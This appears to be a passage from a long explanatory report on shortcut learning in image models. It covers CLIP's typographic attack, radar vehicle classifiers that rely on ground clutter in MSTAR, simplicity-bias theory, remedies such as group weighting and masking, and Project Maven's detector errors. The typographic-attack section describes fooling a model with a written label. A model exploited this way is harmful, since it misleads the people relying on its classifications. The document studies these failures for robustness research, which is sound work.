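A model may also answer before it has examined the picture closely enough. Vo and colleagues found that o3 wrote no reasoning for 36% of the questions. When they let o4-mini crop and enlarge pictures, it did so for only 30% of them, and its accuracy rose by about two percentage points.

Accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell. Vo and colleagues call the decline "overthinking". But the answers were to different questions, and a model may reason longest about the questions that are hardest for it, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors.

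Switching reasoning on and off for the same pictures is a better test. When Alzahrani and colleagues did this with four open models, reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues tried every level of reasoning the models' makers offered, but this barely narrowed the gap with people.

Extra reasoning in words doesn't give these models another look at the picture. Zhang and colleagues point out that the models encode it once and then work from that fixed record, while a person's eyes keep moving to where the next piece of evidence should be. Cropping, enlarging and measuring the picture with code partly make up for this, which would explain why tools raised scores on the rope and grassland tasks so much more than extra reasoning did. But the model still has to use the tools. Comments on the newsletter AGI Friday describe how OpenAI's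 Sol miscounted the digits of a six-digit hand three times in a row, and got it right each time after a prompt to count systematically. Claude Opus 5 was right about the same hand. This anecdote involves only one picture, but it fits the experiments.

### When a label outweighs the object

Written words in an image can also make a model misidentify an object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published in 2021, describes how OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple. CLIP had identified the bare apple as a Granny Smith. With the label on, it identified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence, although the fruit was still in plain view. The researchers called this a typographic attack, which requires only a pen and paper.

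CLIP uses shape more than older classifiers do, but its training also rewards reading. A word visible in a photograph often appears in the caption too, so reading it is an easy way to match the two. The training objective does not reward the model for treating a word stuck on an object differently from the object itself.

Tests of later models have been less direct. Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name into their altered pictures, such as "Adidas" above a shoe with four stripes, and accuracy fell by two to six percentage points. The word strengthened the expectation that was already misleading the models, whereas the word on the apple had named a different object. Accuracy was also already so low that it could not have fallen much further.

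*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested vision-language models on scientific figures with misleading captions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was least affected by the captions and GPT-5.2 came second, ahead of the smaller Phi-4. The ranking stayed the same when a different language model wrote the misleading material.

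## Armoured vehicles recognised by the ground around them

Warnings about classifiers that rely on scenery often include a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers train a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees, and it classifies every held-out photograph correctly. But it does no better than guessing on new photographs from the Pentagon. Somebody then notices that the original photographs of tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

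Nobody has found a record of this experiment, and it is probably a legend. But researchers have repeatedly measured a similar failure in radar pictures of military vehicles.

### The story of the tanks and the weather

Gwern Branwen collected more than 20 versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ in almost every detail. The tanks are in the sun in some and under cloud in others. The network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones in one version, and real tanks from plywood copies in another. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The events take place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and no version cites a report of the experiment.

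The earliest printed version in the survey appears in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of AI research, who called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold the story in a book the same year. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman considered a widely reused data set as a possible origin, but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

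Branwen thinks the story probably began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier on a network that could detect tanks in pictures. He had suggested from the audience that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not say whether anyone checked this. Branwen conjectures, plausibly, that the talk was about work on finding tanks in aerial photographs that Kanal and Randall published in 1964. Their group's methods included a step that discarded overall brightness, which would have made the error in the story unlikely. The army then classified the final reports, so the researchers could not publish the results that might have answered the criticism.

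Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates a real problem, and that people should cite real cases instead. The survey includes one from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose team photographed 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier learned to recognise them.

### Radar pictures and the MSTAR collection

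Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes it receives along the way, as if one very long antenna had received them all. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it useful to armed forces. The brightness of each point in the image shows how strongly that spot reflects the pulses. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the pulses could not reach. Radar researchers call the ground around the vehicle and its shadow "clutter".

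For about 25 years, researchers have tested programs that recognise vehicles in such pictures mainly on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection the US military made in the 1990s. More than half of the studies in the field still use it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The standard test covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers train networks on 3,671 pictures taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, and test them on 3,203 pictures taken at 15 degrees.

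The two sets are otherwise nearly the same. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that both sets show the same vehicles, in the same configuration and at the same positions. *SAIPAS* (2025) notes that all the pictures of one type show the same physical scene from different directions. The patch of grass around the T-72 therefore appears with the label "T-72" in both training and testing.

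A person would see little difference between the patches, which are all flat grassland and mostly at one location, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echo. The parking positions are a likely explanation for the link between ground and label, but perhaps not a complete one, because the records that might fully explain it are not public.

### Hiding the vehicle, the shadow or the ground

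Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces the discovery of this problem in radar images to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well by using the ground that the training and test pictures shared.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network on complete MSTAR pictures, then blacked out parts of the test pictures. The table shows the share it classified correctly across all ten vehicle types, and separately for the BRDM-2 scout car, the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun.

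| Visible parts | All types | BRDM-2 | T-72 | ZSU-23-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and ground | 98% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Shadow and ground | 27% | 88% | 0% | 4% |
| Vehicle and ground | 65% | 13% | 94% | 72% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 9% | 17% | 99% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 3% | 16% | 99% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Ground only | 23% | 37% | 0% | 4% |

Hiding the ground reduced recognition almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The network still recognised most of the scout cars when the car was hidden, but hardly any when the ground was hidden. It recognised the anti-aircraft gun from the vehicle alone, but the T-72 only when both the tank and the ground were visible.

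Accuracy figures for a single vehicle type can mislead. The network classified the truck correctly in 97% of the pictures that showed only ground, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may have defaulted to "truck" when no type was a clear match. The training data also contained no blacked-out pictures, so part of every drop in accuracy may be due to their unfamiliarity.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, turned such comparisons into a single figure for each region. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the vehicle (V), the shadow (S) and the ground (G), and v is the raw score that the network gives to the correct type when only certain regions are visible. The value of the ground is the average rise in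 v when the ground is added, over all the orders in which the three regions could appear:

φ(G) = ⅓[v(G) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(G,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(G,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(G,V,S) − v(V,S)]

The accuracies in the table can illustrate the formula. If accuracy on a blank picture is assumed to be 10%, the level expected from guessing, the three regions together add 88 percentage points. The formula assigns 33 of these to the ground, 41.5 to the vehicle and 13.5 to the shadow.

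Li and colleagues calculated the shares for eight convolutional networks, filling the hidden regions with faint noise instead of black. The ground's share ranged from 27% to 50% and was larger than the vehicle's in four networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny, the network with the highest test accuracy (98.2%), relied most on the ground, which contributed 50%, compared with 27% for the vehicle.

They also looked for the property of the ground that the networks used. One candidate was the contrast between vehicle and ground, measured in decibels:

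contrast = 20 · log₁₀(average brightness of the vehicle / average brightness of the ground)

A vehicle four times as bright as its surroundings has a contrast of about 12 decibels. The average contrast differed between vehicle types but was nearly the same in the training and test sets, so it helped predict the label. When the researchers rescaled the brightness of the ground so that each picture had a random contrast between 11 and 14 decibels, the ground's share fell. The larger networks still used the ground a good deal, apparently because its texture remained.

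Some of what these studies count as ground may contain information about the vehicle. Radar pulses can bounce between a vehicle and the soil beside it, which leaves traces of the vehicle's structure outside its outline. The outlines also came from 3D models and do not always fit the images.

Shaya reduced both problems by hiding a large square of the same size in every picture. The square covered the middle 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 picture, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. A ConvNeXt network trained and tested on these frames was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels exposed more of the ground near the vehicle but raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the useful information was not concentrated there. Because the network trained on the frames alone, these results show how well the ground predicts the label, but not how much a network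 uses the ground when it can also see the vehicle. The earlier studies come closer to measuring that.

### What a score of 99% means

Published accuracies on the standard MSTAR test have been close to 99% for several years. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on complete pictures and 98.5% on pictures that showed only the central square with the vehicle, so the vehicles contain enough information for a near-perfect score. A score of 99% could come from a network that recognises vehicles or from one that depends heavily on the grass. Differences of a few tenths of a point between methods are weak evidence of which one recognises vehicles better.

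Even the 98.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because the test vehicles are the same ones used in training. A network could be recognising an individual T-72 by its fittings or the position of its turret, and another T-72 might look quite different on radar.

Camus and colleagues tested networks without this advantage. They trained them on simulated radar pictures, made from 3D models available on the internet that did not exactly match the MSTAR vehicles, and did not try to reproduce the real ground. An ordinary network trained this way classified only 24% of the real MSTAR test pictures correctly. Shifting the simulated vehicles within the picture raised this to 43%, and combining more varied training pictures with training against adversarial examples raised it to 75%.

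Earlier researchers had reported about 95% after training on simulated pictures, but their simulations copied the actual vehicles and their positions in detail. Errors in the simulation also made the task harder for Camus and colleagues, so their lower scores do not measure the effect of the ground alone.

### New collections and new scenes

Several research groups have built image collections that make it harder for a classifier to rely on the ground. Belloni's team at Cranfield University used a laboratory radar to image scale models of three military vehicles, with different backgrounds for training and testing. The design that scored 98% on MSTAR scored 92% on this collection, and 79% without artificially varied training images. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) uses a collection of nine vehicle types from March and July 2022, so researchers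 can train on one date and test on the other.

The largest dataset is ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues recorded with a radar on a drone. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The researchers report 194,324 pictures, though Shaya points out that they counted each picture twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on images that differed in various ways from those used in training. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt and for SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

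| What differs between training and testing | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random division) | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Height angle of the radar | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Direction from which the radar sees the vehicle | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Scene | 16.5% | 19.5% |

Every test that changed the conditions used far fewer training pictures than the first test, which would lower the scores anyway. But the polarisation and height-angle tests used the same number, and their results still differ by about 40 points. Accuracy held up fairly well when only the radar's settings changed. The scenes in those tests were the same as in training, so the networks could still use the surroundings. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested a move from a drone to a satellite, which would also change the level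 of detail.

The scene test used the two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, for training and the three cluttered ones for testing. Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks had trouble with the new backgrounds. Shaya checked this by training ConvNeXt networks on whole pictures, on a square around the vehicle, or on the surroundings with that square removed.

| Visible part | Random division | Held-out pictures from the simple scenes | New scenes |
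|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Surroundings only | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The surroundings predict the vehicle type well in this collection too, even though it has five settings instead of one. A separate check showed that the position of the square revealed very little about the type. But in new scenes, the network scored eight points higher without the surroundings.

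That gain is small compared with the total loss. Accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8% for a network given only the vehicle, so reliance on the distant background explains only part of the failure. In the cluttered scenes, buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle or add echoes that overlap the vehicle's own, and covering the surroundings does not correct either problem.

Pretraining on radar pictures did not help. When Shaya removed the vehicles, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on the random division of ATRNet-STAR, about four to six points more than ConvNeXt. The two models scored almost the same on whole pictures, so the standard test would not have revealed the difference. On whole pictures of new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% and ConvNeXt 22.8%. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, which suggests that the ranking depends on details of training.

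Neither collection is suited to testing whether a network can tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Liu and colleagues combined the two in one test of 50 vehicle types, on which SARATR-X scored 85.2%. But an American radar of the 1990s produced all the images of military vehicles, while a much newer Chinese radar produced those of the 40 civilian types, in finer detail. A network could separate the two groups by the traces each radar left in the images, much as the X-ray networks could tell one hospital's scans from another's.

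### Vehicles missing from the library

The angle at which the radar points down also limits what a network can recognise. Shaya trained networks on the same number of pictures per type (230) but varied the angles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the 230 pictures over more angles did not help.

A military library of reference pictures may cover most vehicles at a given angle but lack a few. To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on pictures of all 40 types at 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees, then tested them at 60 degrees. The networks scored 9.0% on the ten missing types. With no training pictures of any type at 60 degrees, the score was 22.4%, so adding pictures of other vehicles at that angle had made the missing ones harder to recognise.

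The network labelled 89.5% of the pictures of missing types as one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. According to Shaya, it had come to use the look of a steep radar angle as a clue to the label, since only those 30 types had appeared that way in training. The network had no "unknown" option, so it had to name some vehicle. Shaya describes these errors as confident identifications, but the published results include only the types the network named, not the probabilities it assigned to them.

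Radar operators normally know the radar's angle. Shaya therefore suggests that a recognition system compare the angle of each new picture with the closest angle on file for each candidate vehicle, and pass the picture to a human analyst when the difference is large.

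## Why training picks these features, and what reduces the reliance

The vehicles in MSTAR images alone contain enough information for a near-perfect score, but networks trained on whole radar images still used the ground. A calculation with two features shows how ordinary training can produce this result.

### One step of training

Suppose a classifier must label pictures +1 for a cow or −1 for a camel. It receives two numbers per picture, a background feature of size 3 and a shape feature of size 1, and both always have the same sign as the label. A cow gives (3, 1) and a camel gives (−3, −1). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

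score = + (shape weight × shape)

It then turns the score into a probability of "cow", 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). This is a logistic classifier, which works much like the last layer of a neural network.

Both weights start at zero, so every picture gets a score of 0 and a probability of 50%. With the usual loss, the training program changes each weight by

learning rate × (1 − probability of the correct label) × label × feature

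At a learning rate of 1, the background weight becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the shape weight becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A cow on grass now scores 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, with 4.5 of that from the background. The classifier correctly labels it a cow with 99.3% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the background feature flips to −3 and the score is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, so the classifier labels the cow a camel with 98.2% confidence.

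More training on the same pictures doesn't help. The correct label already has a probability of 99.3%, so the next step is about 75 times smaller than the first, and every step increases the two weights in the same three-to-one ratio.

A few counterexamples change the outcome. Suppose the background conflicts with the label in one picture out of ten, and the program averages each step over all the pictures. The first step gives weights of 1.2 and 0.5, so the classifier still gets the conflicting pictures wrong. The high loss on those pictures then lowers the background weight, and after ten steps the classifier gets every picture right.

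### Simple features and easily extracted features

In this example, size stands for how easily a model can extract a feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this availability and distinguishes it from predictivity, the share of training examples in which a feature indicates the right label. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts both terms but describes availability as much harder to define mathematically.

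Hermann and colleagues made artificial data with two features. One indicated the right label 90% of the time. The other was usually less predictive, but they amplified it. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the amplified feature more than the statistically best classifier would, and with enough amplification they relied on it more than on the more predictive one. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the amplified feature. Linear models, such as the logistic classifier above, had little of this bias, which fits the calculation with one conflicting picture in ten.

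In a picture, a feature that covers more pixels is more available. A ResNet-18 was trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle, even if the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks use them so much. In pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in the wrong setting.

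*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found a more extreme preference for simple features. It calls a feature simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the labels. One straight cut is enough for the simplest features, while a complex feature may have the two labels in several alternating bands.

In one experiment, researchers stacked a handwritten digit above each photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four well-known convolutional networks learned to use the digit and ignored the photograph. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change the networks' answers, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from.

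The networks relied on the simple feature even when this made them less accurate. In another data set, a network could reach 95% accuracy using the simple feature and 100% using any one of the complex features. Small networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% when that feature was removed. Combining several networks, or training them against adversarial examples, did not make them use the complex features.

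These data sets are artificial, partly because features are hard to define in ordinary photographs, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. According to *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), networks do not entirely ignore complex features when a simple feature predicts the label only for some subgroups. This is closer to the result for the pasted birds, where an ordinary network did not ignore the birds.

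### More varied pictures

The most direct remedy is to add training pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Developers may do this when they retrain a military detector for new terrain. More varied pictures also helped the radar networks of Camus and colleagues.

Adding more pictures of the same kind can also help, but only if some of them contradict the shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares training to finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus corrections for its errors. Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong for 5% of pictures, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the background rule takes about 0.29 bits per picture, so the shape rule gives the shorter description only when there are more than about 3,100 pictures.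 If the background rule were never wrong, it would give the shorter description however many pictures were added.

Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly artificial test moved from simple to complex features in the order this account predicts. The account also predicts that more data can do harm when the complex feature a network eventually learns is an unreliable cue from the surroundings.

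Developers can generate counterexamples instead of collecting them. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a generator alters a training picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the true category has changed too. If only the background has changed, developers add the altered picture to the training set with its original label. Nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand, but the teacher must be able to recognise the true category.

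Removing a shortcut can lower a classifier's score on pictures from the original source, as it did for the network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on grey digits.

### Weighting the worst-served group

If counterexamples are rare, the training program can give them more weight. Sagawa and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, their collection of birds pasted onto land and water. They divided it into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and trained networks to minimise

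the largest, over the four groups, of the average loss within the group

The program keeps an importance for each group, raises it while that group's loss is high, and scales the training steps by that importance. The logistic example shows why this can work. If agreeing and conflicting pictures count equally, their effects on the background weight cancel out, and the first step gives the background a weight of 0 and the shape a weight of 0.5.

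The method is less effective when a large network can memorise its training pictures. The network memorised the few training pictures of waterbirds on land, so no group had a high training loss any more. Its accuracy on the worst group of test pictures was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% after ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the network from memorising everything, and accuracy on the worst group rose to 84.6%. With ordinary training, the same penalty reduced that accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the average loss could stay low even when the loss on the smallest group was high.

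Sagawa and colleagues then added a term to each group's loss that was larger for small groups, and tuned all the methods over a wider range of settings:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Drawing equally from each group | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Weighting the worst-served group | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Accuracy for the worst group rose by nearly 28 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Drawing equally from each group achieved most of that gain and lowered average accuracy by about half as much. On a text task, though, drawing equally did slightly worse than ordinary training, while giving more weight to the worst-served group still helped.

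Both methods require knowing the spurious feature in advance, because every training picture must have a label for its group. An automatic search for spurious features can suggest what to label, but weighting by background does not reduce reliance on a compression trace that nobody has noticed.

### Retraining the last layer

Another method takes less computation because it retrains only the last layer of the network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that ordinary training teaches a network features of both the object and the background. The method therefore trains the network normally, then replaces its last layer with a new one fitted on a smaller set in which every group is equally common. The background no longer predicts the label in that set, so the new layer gives it less weight.

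Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared this with group weighting on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which the scene and an accompanying object are both shortcuts. The figures are averages for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | UrbanCars: average | UrbanCars: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8% | 75.8% | 94.7% | 47.7% |
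| Weighting the worst-served group | 95.0% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 68.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | 96.1% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 66.2% |

Retraining the last layer lost only 0.6 to 0.7 points of average accuracy and did nearly as well on the worst group. Someone still has to know which feature is spurious, but only the smaller dataset needs group labels.

The method can work only if the earlier layers have kept the features of the object. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examines this assumption. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Fitting the new classifier to selected features from all the layers significantly improved accuracy on the worst group in several standard tests.

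### Masking the background

Another option is to remove the background before giving the picture to the network. When Wang and Lu did this, accuracy on the worst group rose from 75.8% to 85.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 63.8% on UrbanCars. Average accuracy fell by just under three points on both. Accuracy fell most where the background had helped. On Waterbirds pictures whose background matched the bird, it fell from 98.1% to 93.0%.

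Wang and Lu also tested how long the background's influence remains removable inside the network. They processed each picture twice, once as it was and once with the background removed or replaced. At one layer at a time, they took the internal values at the background's location from the second run and put them into the first. They then measured how much of the background's effect this removed:

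removable share = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score without the background)

A score of 1 means that the swap works as well as removing the background from the picture, and 0 means that it has no effect. The score was high in early layers, then collapsed, typically between 57% and 66% of the way through the network, and stayed low. By then the background had affected values elsewhere, so replacing those at its original location no longer helped. The phrase "keep using visual cues after they are removed" in the paper's subtitle refers to removal inside the network, not to a classifier that remembers a background from an earlier picture.

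The researchers used this result to build a correction called Evidence Reset. For each picture, a small added network chooses a layer before the collapse and fills in the background's values from the surrounding ones. The original classifier stays unchanged. Accuracy on the worst group reached 93.8% on Waterbirds and 77.3% on UrbanCars, and average accuracy fell by at most half a point. Evidence Reset also brought predictions closer to those for pictures without the background than any other method did, but it was trained to do that, so this measure favours it.

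Evidence Reset needs an outline of the spurious region for every picture, including those it processes in use. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs outlines only during training. It adds a term to the loss that directs a robot model's attention to the objects it must handle and to the robot itself. On four simulated tasks with irrelevant objects scattered on the table, one model's success rates rose from 46–61% to 73–88%. They also rose slightly without the extra objects. Because these tests involved robots handling objects, the size of the gain may not carry over to classifiers.

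Masking requires a developer to know where the object is, but not which part of the scenery is misleading. It cannot remove a shortcut that lies within the object's outline, such as a compression trace or a surface texture. Differences in the object itself also remain, which is one reason covering the surroundings helped so little with radar pictures of new scenes.

### Training that imitates infant vision

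Newborns see blurred shapes with little contrast or colour, whereas networks normally train on sharp pictures from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gathered measurements of how eyesight develops from birth to age 25 and applied that progression to training pictures. In one version, each pass through the training set represents two months of life. The early pictures are blurred and faint, so it is hard for the network to use fine texture.

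They trained ResNet-50 networks on 1.5 million photographs and adjusted how strong the early limits were and how long they lasted:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Version that favours accuracy | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Balanced version | 0.83 | about 4 points below ordinary |

A third version, which favoured shape still more, reached a shape bias of 0.90. Gradually increasing the contrast mattered most. In a separate comparison, it alone raised shape bias to 0.73, while gradually sharpening blurred pictures reached only 0.41. Shuffling the order of the stages made the networks rely less on shape.

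Shape bias alone can mislead. A more informative test in the same study used scenes whose parts were arranged to form a large hidden shape. The network with the strongest shape bias identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It identified the scene in 20.1%, compared with about 60% for other models.

This method doesn't require anyone to identify a spurious feature, but it assumes that a network shouldn't rely on fine texture. That assumption is doubtful for many aerial pictures, such as those of farmland. Blurring also leaves a large patch of snow clearly visible, so a network could still learn to use it if all the wolves in the training pictures stood on snow.

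A method called a feature sieve is based on a different assumption, that spurious features are the ones a network learns quickly. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, suppress features already available in the early layers to make room for more complex ones later. They acknowledge that the simple feature is sometimes the right one, so they set the strength of the suppression by how well the network performs on new data.

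### The remedies with very few counterexamples

Studies of new methods often use different image collections and settings, and most include hundreds of counterexamples, which are pictures that break the usual pattern. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on the same ResNet-18 networks with far fewer counterexamples. They used synthetic squares, portraits, tissue slides from two hospitals and microscope pictures of ovarian follicles. In eight of the nine tests, each group of counterexamples had only eight pictures for training and two for choosing settings.

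Two of the methods first find a direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the spurious feature. One removes the component along that direction from every picture's values, and the other penalises the network for responding to it. The table averages the results over the nine tests.

| Method | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7% | 22.3% |
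| Retraining the last layer | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Weighting the worst-served group | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the feature's direction | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalising the response to the feature | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Generating counterexamples | 84.1% | 63.4% |

With the best method, accuracy on the worst group averaged 63.4%, far below the figures of around 90% on Waterbirds. On one version of the tissue slides, generating counterexamples lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

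The ranking calls for some caution. Bender helped invent the top-ranked method. In these tests, that method's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased collection would not have. A human expert could be the teacher instead, but that would take time. Retraining the last layer was at a disadvantage because the researchers had no spare pictures for it and reused ones the network had mostly memorised. They also applied group weighting to finished networks, although it normally guides training from the start.

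All the methods except generating counterexamples used correct labels for the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to replace these with labels from an automatic tool, which sorts pictures by the parts that influenced the network. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine tests. In one of those, only 20% of the pictures it put into a small group belonged there. On the tissue slides, it sometimes picked out a black bar across a few pictures instead of the colour difference between the hospitals.

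Choosing the settings was also hard because the validation set had only two pictures from each rare group. A poor model could get both right by luck, so a good validation score often did not carry over to the test.

### Declining to answer

A model can also leave unfamiliar pictures to a person. The simplest way is to have the model answer only when its confidence is above a set threshold. This requires no knowledge of the spurious feature, but a person has to classify the remaining pictures.

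In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background indicated the right animal in 95% of the pictures. A model that also weighed the shape was 99.4% confident when shape and background agreed and 68% confident when they conflicted. If it refused to answer when less than 90% confident, it would classify 86% of the pictures from the original source and get 99.4% of those right. If the pairing of animals and backgrounds reversed, it would classify only 14% and get 32% of those right, but the jump in refusals would show the operator that something had changed.

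A model that relied only on the background would give no such warning. Its confidence would be 95% for every picture, so the model would never decline to answer, and after the reversal it would be wrong 95% of the time. The logistic classifier also gives no warning about the cow on the beach, which it misclassifies with 98.2% confidence.

The networks that Shah and colleagues tested remained confident when several complex features contradicted the simple one. The researchers conclude that methods that detect unfamiliar pictures from a model's outputs may fail. Running several networks and declining to classify a picture when they disagree may not help either, because the combined networks in these tests all relied on the same simplest feature.

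A check that does not use the model's output, such as Shaya's proposed check of the radar's angle, avoids this problem. But Shaya's check can catch only a change in angle, so it would miss unfamiliar ground seen from a familiar angle.

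## Project Maven: military detectors moved from desert to jungle and snow

Military detectors have also had trouble with new terrain and new viewing angles. The best-documented case is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department launched in April 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Most of what outsiders know about its performance comes from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* (W. W. Norton, 2026) draws on more than 200 interviews. The book's figures are hard to check because the programme's budget is secret and reporters have long been unable to get its records through freedom-of-information requests, as Kraus (2026) notes in a review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

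"Maven" now refers both to a set of object detectors and to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform. The detectors mark vehicles, people, buildings and ships in video and satellite images. The platform shows these detections on a map with other intelligence and helps staff choose targets and weapons. A strike planned on the platform may not involve a detector, so a mistaken strike isn't necessarily a failure of image recognition.

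### Flying school buses

The US armed forces were recording far more drone video than people could watch. Manson told The Verge, in the interview *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, that they sometimes analysed as little as 4% of it. But good training pictures were scarce. A single detector might need 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book. Manson told The Wire China that the team could not use the older footage it found in storage. Military volunteers labelled pictures inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on them.

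At the end of 2017, the team sent its first detectors to Somalia, where they labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, the software labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Without access to the images and models, outsiders can't tell whether the clouds' colour, outline or some other feature caused the error.

Flickering labels also distracted the analysts. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the labels flickered because the software assessed each video frame separately and might detect an object in one frame but miss it in the next.

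This also makes accuracy figures harder to interpret. Suppose a detector finds a truck in 70% of frames, its misses are random, and the video runs at 30 frames a second. The label will be missing from about nine frames each second, but practically every second of video will show it at least once. The detector's success rate is 70% if testers count frames and nearly 100% if they count trucks. Manson's interviews give several accuracy figures without specifying how the testers counted.

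The analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the software, but tried it again after Maven sent someone who understood their work to help adjust it. One question was whether to mark an object with a box or a blob, because a blob could hide a weapon or anything else a person was carrying on their shoulder. According to Kraus, more than half of the detections were still wrong after these adjustments.

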